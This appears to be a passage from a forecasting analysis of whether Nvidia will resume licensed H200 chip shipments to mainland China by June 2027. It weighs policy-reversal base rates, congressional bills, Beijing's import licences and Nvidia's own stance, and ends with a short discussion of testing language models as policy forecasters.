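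- Any data-centre chip that needs a BIS licence for China counts, including one that Nvidia hasn't announced yet. Smuggled chips don't.
- A licence, an order, a payment or a plan to resume is not a shipment.
- If Nvidia says only "China", the answer is Yes unless the company or the US government says that every chip stopped in Hong Kong.
- Chips in Hong Kong that customers already own don't count when they cross the border. Stock that Nvidia still owns does.
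- A Yes stands even if the shipments stop again.

The rule on Hong Kong is a compromise. Nvidia's accounts group Hong Kong with China, so the company might ship to Shenzhen for months without using the word "mainland". Under a stricter rule, the question could then resolve No even though shipments to the mainland had resumed.

In practice, Nvidia has until about the third week of May 2027 to make a shipment that counts, which is earlier than the deadline suggests. Its current quarter ends on 31 January 2027 and the next on 2 May, so it will probably publish results in late February and late May. Results for the quarter that includes June come out in August, so a June shipment would count only if an executive happened to mention it before then.

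### A base rate, and what it is a base rate of

Calculating a base rate requires deciding what to count before counting. One reasonable rule is to count each executive decision on AI chip exports that undid an earlier decision or turned policy in the opposite direction, over the 22 months from Trump's return to office in January 2025 to November 2026. Each decision counts from the date of its announcement, and the licences and rules that only carried it out don't count.

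That gives four reversals: the end of the diffusion rule in May 2025, the H20 assurances in July, the H200 announcement in December and the remote-access rule in November 2026. If reversals arrive at random at a constant rate, the expected number in the next three months is 4 ÷ 22 × 3, or 0.545, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.545) ≈ 42%

A narrower count, limited to decisions that undid a specific earlier one, excludes the remote-access rule, which mostly added something new. A wider count, covering every export control on AI or chips, adds the lifting of the controls on chip-design software in mid-2025 and the withdrawal of the Anthropic directive in June 2026.

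| Counting rule | Reversals in 22 months | Chance of at least one in three months | Chance of at least one by 30 June 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undid a specific earlier decision | 3 | 34% | 60% |
| Undid a decision or turned the direction | 4 | 42% | 71% |
| The same, for all AI and chip controls | 6 | 56% | 84% |

All three rules are defensible, but their figures differ by up to 22 points over three months, so anyone who quotes one should also state the rule behind it.

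#### Summits and lobbying

The assumption that reversals arrive at random is doubtful. Three of the four came within seven months in 2025, followed by none for eleven months. They also tend to follow Huang's meetings with Trump. The two met four days before the H20 assurances. According to Fortune (2025), Huang met Trump again on 3 December 2025 and separately met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee the same day. Trump announced the H200 decision five days later.

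Outsiders had some warning that time. A letter to Lutnick on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites a Reuters story from 21 November 2025 reporting that Washington was considering H200 sales.

As a made-up example, suppose that six of the 22 months were busy, meaning they had a summit, a round of trade talks or a known meeting between Huang and Trump, and that three of the four reversals fell in those months. The rate is then 0.5 reversals a month in busy months and 0.06 in quiet ones. A quarter with no busy months has a 17% chance of a reversal, and a quarter with one has a 46% chance. The 42% figure is an average across different kinds of quarter, and few quarters may have a chance close to it.

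The apparent link between Huang's meetings with officials and policy reversals could still be partly hindsight, because he met officials often and journalists look for a meeting after a decision. In April 2025, for example, he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago just before a ban, not a reversal. A proper test would be to list all the meetings first and then count how many were followed by a reversal within, say, a month.

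#### A base rate for this question

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of a reversal wouldn't answer the June question. Washington already allows H200 sales, so the reversal that matters is a withdrawal of that permission, and none of the four reversals was a withdrawal of that kind.

The closest precedents are the times Washington stopped Nvidia from selling a chip that it was legally selling in China. This has happened twice since the first controls in October 2022, to the A800 in 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. Two events in 49 months imply a 24% chance of another by the end of June, and so a 76% chance that permission remains in place. Because there are so few events, the estimate is sensitive to the count. The chance of another would be 13% if there had been one event and 43% if there had been four.

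### Washington's permission

The best evidence of the administration's intentions is how its officials handle applications. Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Trump has also stood by Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports Huang's disclosure that the president called him twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The administration therefore probably won't withdraw the licences on its own initiative, which adds perhaps 8 points to the 76%.

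Congress is moving in the opposite direction. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China on the day Huang resigned, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

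| Bill | Main effect | Bearing on the June question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Small, because the H200 stays under case-by-case review |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Indirect, through Beijing's reaction |
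| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Almost none |

The headline "Congress to ban chip sales to China" is therefore about a different chip. A forecaster who cut the estimate sharply because of it would make the same kind of mistake as someone who read only the title of the A800 question.

The bills will probably become law, and 80% seems a fair estimate. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. In the same story, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gives one of the few published probabilities, as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures pass. His estimate deserves little weight, because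 65% is his upper limit and his group campaigns on the subject. Scott's approval is much better evidence. An estimate of 95% would be too high, because Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from last year's defence bill late in the process.

If the 30-day window would lower the chance of usable H200 licences by 5 points, an 80% chance of the law lowers the forecast by 4 points. The chance that Washington permits the sales is then 76 + 8 − 4, or 80%.

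The Congress that meets in January will probably affect the political mood around chip exports more than the law. Bills that don't pass in December lapse, a free-standing chip bill would be unlikely to become law in under six months, and the next defence bill would normally come at the end of 2027. But hearings will continue, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects more questions about the H200 and H20 next year, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

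### Beijing's permission

Huang said on 3 December 2025 that he wasn't sure China would accept the H200 even if Washington allowed it (Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025). He was right to doubt it, since more than eight months passed between Trump's announcement and the first reports of deliveries to the mainland. That is longer than the time left before the June deadline, but a second round should be quicker because Beijing has since set up case-by-case import licences.

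Beijing has used its import licences sparingly. Each Chinese company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but several companies have obtained only about 10,000. Hong Kong can't supply the power to run the chips held there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, so the companies have reason to keep pressing Beijing to let the chips into the mainland.

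If the figure of 600,000 chips in stock in Hong Kong is right, Beijing could admit six more rounds of 10,000 chips for each of the ten approved companies before anyone needed a new shipment from Nvidia. Looser import limits would therefore raise this forecast only a little, though they would help Chinese cloud companies a lot.

Beijing's conduct since August shows that officials will let some chips in, and it deserves far more weight than Huang's year-old remark or the long refusal before the summer. A reasonable illustrative probability that they will permit at least one new shipment is 70%.

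### Nvidia's choice

Nvidia's own decision is the step most likely to keep shipments from resuming. Kress announced the halt in November and said there were no current plans for further shipments, according to Reuters. Her statement deserves the most weight in this forecast because Nvidia is the company that has to act. The outlook it published the same day deserves almost none, because its earlier outlooks didn't help predict its China sales.

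Huang's return weakens Kress's statement a little, since she was only the interim chief executive and Huang had spent years lobbying for these sales. But he came back to an investigation, and House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. At the Senate hearing two days later, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). One Republican senator wants subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

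Licensed sales make up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, so they are a poor reason to provoke these people. On 30 November Nvidia said it would make cloud customers outside the United States install software that can track its chips for government audits. This is more likely an attempt to calm Congress than a first step towards selling to China again under closer supervision.

The one good argument for a higher estimate is that Washington has cut off Nvidia's main chips for China three times, and each time the company was selling something there again within about half a year. It had the A800 ready weeks after the first controls, was shipping replacements by February 2024 after the October 2023 rule, and sold its first licensed H20s within six months of the 2025 ban. But in all three cases Nvidia wanted to sell and the government blocked it, whereas this time the government permits the sales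 and Nvidia stopped by itself.

If both governments let Nvidia ship, the chance that it ships and confirms in time seems to be about 24%, averaged over friendly and hostile political conditions.

### Market prices and the share price

No site appears to have a live market on this question. Kalshi's H200 delivery contract has very probably settled. The closest remaining market is Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China*, which has a deadline of 1 April 2027. In May 2026 it stood at 24%, with 33 traders.

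The 24% price deserves no weight. It is seven months old, and the market is about Nvidia selling "top GPUs" as it did before the 2022 controls. The market's creator leans towards counting only Nvidia's best chip or one very close to it. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's latest, so the market would still be at No even if every H200 in Hong Kong crossed the border. The illustrative figure for Nvidia's choice is also 24%, but that is a coincidence.

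Nvidia's share price deserves no weight in the forecast either. The company has lost more than $2 trillion of market value since its record high in October, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and most of that loss is unrelated to whether it sells a few billion dollars' worth of H200s in China.

### Multiplying the links

Each of the three probabilities is an average over different political conditions, and conditions that make one step more likely usually make the others more likely too. Multiplying them (80% × 70% × 24% = 13%) is therefore wrong. A simple way to account for this is to consider two scenarios: a thaw, in which the US and China are exchanging concessions and Congress has turned to other issues, and a freeze, in which neither is true.

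| | Thaw | Freeze | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this climate | 40% | 60% | |
| Washington permits | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Beijing permits | 85% | 60% | 70% |
| Nvidia ships and confirms in time, if allowed | 45% | 10% | 24% |
| All three | 36% | 4% | 17% |

The 17% averages the bottom row. Conditional probabilities give the same result. If Washington still permits the sales, a thaw is somewhat more likely, so Beijing's probability rises from 70% to 72%. If both governments permit them, a thaw is more likely again, and Nvidia's rises from 24% to 30%:

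0.80 × 0.72 × 0.30 ≈ 17%

Treating the links as independent gives a figure about a fifth too low. The error would be much larger for a chain with more links, or with links that depend more strongly on the same summit.

Assuming independence can also make the forecast too high. If Washington permits the chips only with location trackers, as the Chip Security Act may require, Beijing may be less willing to admit them. If the probability that Beijing admits them, given Washington's permission, were 50% instead of 72%, the probability that both governments allow them would be 12%, slightly lower than a forecast that assumes independence.

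### The forecast, and what would change it

The final range is 10% to 30%, with 17% as the single forecast to record and score. The range comes mostly from the climate, which is the hardest input to defend. The forecast rises from 11% to 27% as the assumed chance of a thaw rises from 20% to 70%. The top of the range extends to 30% because Nvidia has a record of finding a way back into China.

These are rough estimates of how far particular news should move the 17%:

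| Event | New forecast | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defence bill becomes law with the H200 still under case-by-case review | 16% | The forecast already assumes that this is likely |
| The final text extends the ban to the H200 | 3% | Washington's permission falls to about 15% |
| BIS suspends H200 licences by letter | 4% | It could still change its mind by May |
| Trump and Xi announce a deal that covers chip sales | 36% | This is the thaw |
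| Beijing admits most of the stock in Hong Kong | 17% to 20% | It signals goodwill but reduces the need for new chips |
| Beijing tells companies to refuse chips with trackers | 9% | Its probability halves |
| Nvidia's February results: preparing to ship again | 45% | The weakest link has improved, but the deadline is close |
| Nvidia's February results: still not shipping | 10% | One of two scheduled chances to confirm has gone |
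| Nvidia's May results: still not shipping | 2% | The next results come after the deadline |

The first dated event is on 17 December, when the Senate Banking Committee wants to hear from Lutnick. It has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come. His attendance should hardly change the forecast, but a statement that the Commerce Department was reviewing existing H200 licences should lower it by several points.

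A table like this needs a check, because the possible forecasts after an event have to average out to the forecast before it. For February, suppose there is a 5% chance that Nvidia confirms new shipments, an 8% chance that it is preparing them and an 87% chance that nothing has changed:

0.05 × 100% + 0.08 × 45% + 0.87 × 10% ≈ 17%

If the result had been 25%, either today's forecast would be too low or some of the February ones too high. The sum also shows how the forecast will probably move over the next few months. Most of the time nothing happens, and the forecast should then drift down towards 10%. A forecaster who is still at 17% in March without any new reason has not accounted for the shorter time left before the deadline.

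### Can language models do this?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well language models forecast American chip-control decisions. The nearest candidate is *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a policy-analysis benchmark that collects 1,233 laws, rules and other official texts. Human annotators labelled 679 policy cases, and models must predict whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether each gains or loses.

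The October 2022 chip rule is the paper's running example, but it doesn't test foresight, because the researchers train on measures from before 2024 and test on later ones. They score predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted measures that a model gets right and the share of failed ones. Forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same under this score, so it reveals little about how accurate the model's probabilities are.

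The design would have trouble with the H20 ban and its reversal in any case, because every record in the benchmark starts from an official publication and neither of them began with one. A model could do very well on published measures and still fail to predict an is-informed letter.

A useful test would give a model only the documents available on a given day, such as 8 April 2025, and ask for the probability of an H20 ban by the end of the month. As in a test of human forecasters, the questions would also have to cover changes that never happened. But a current model's training data probably includes the ban and its reversal, and restricting the documents wouldn't remove that information. The cleanest test is to record forecasts now for events that haven't happened yet. The defence bill would give a result within weeks, and the June question within seven months.
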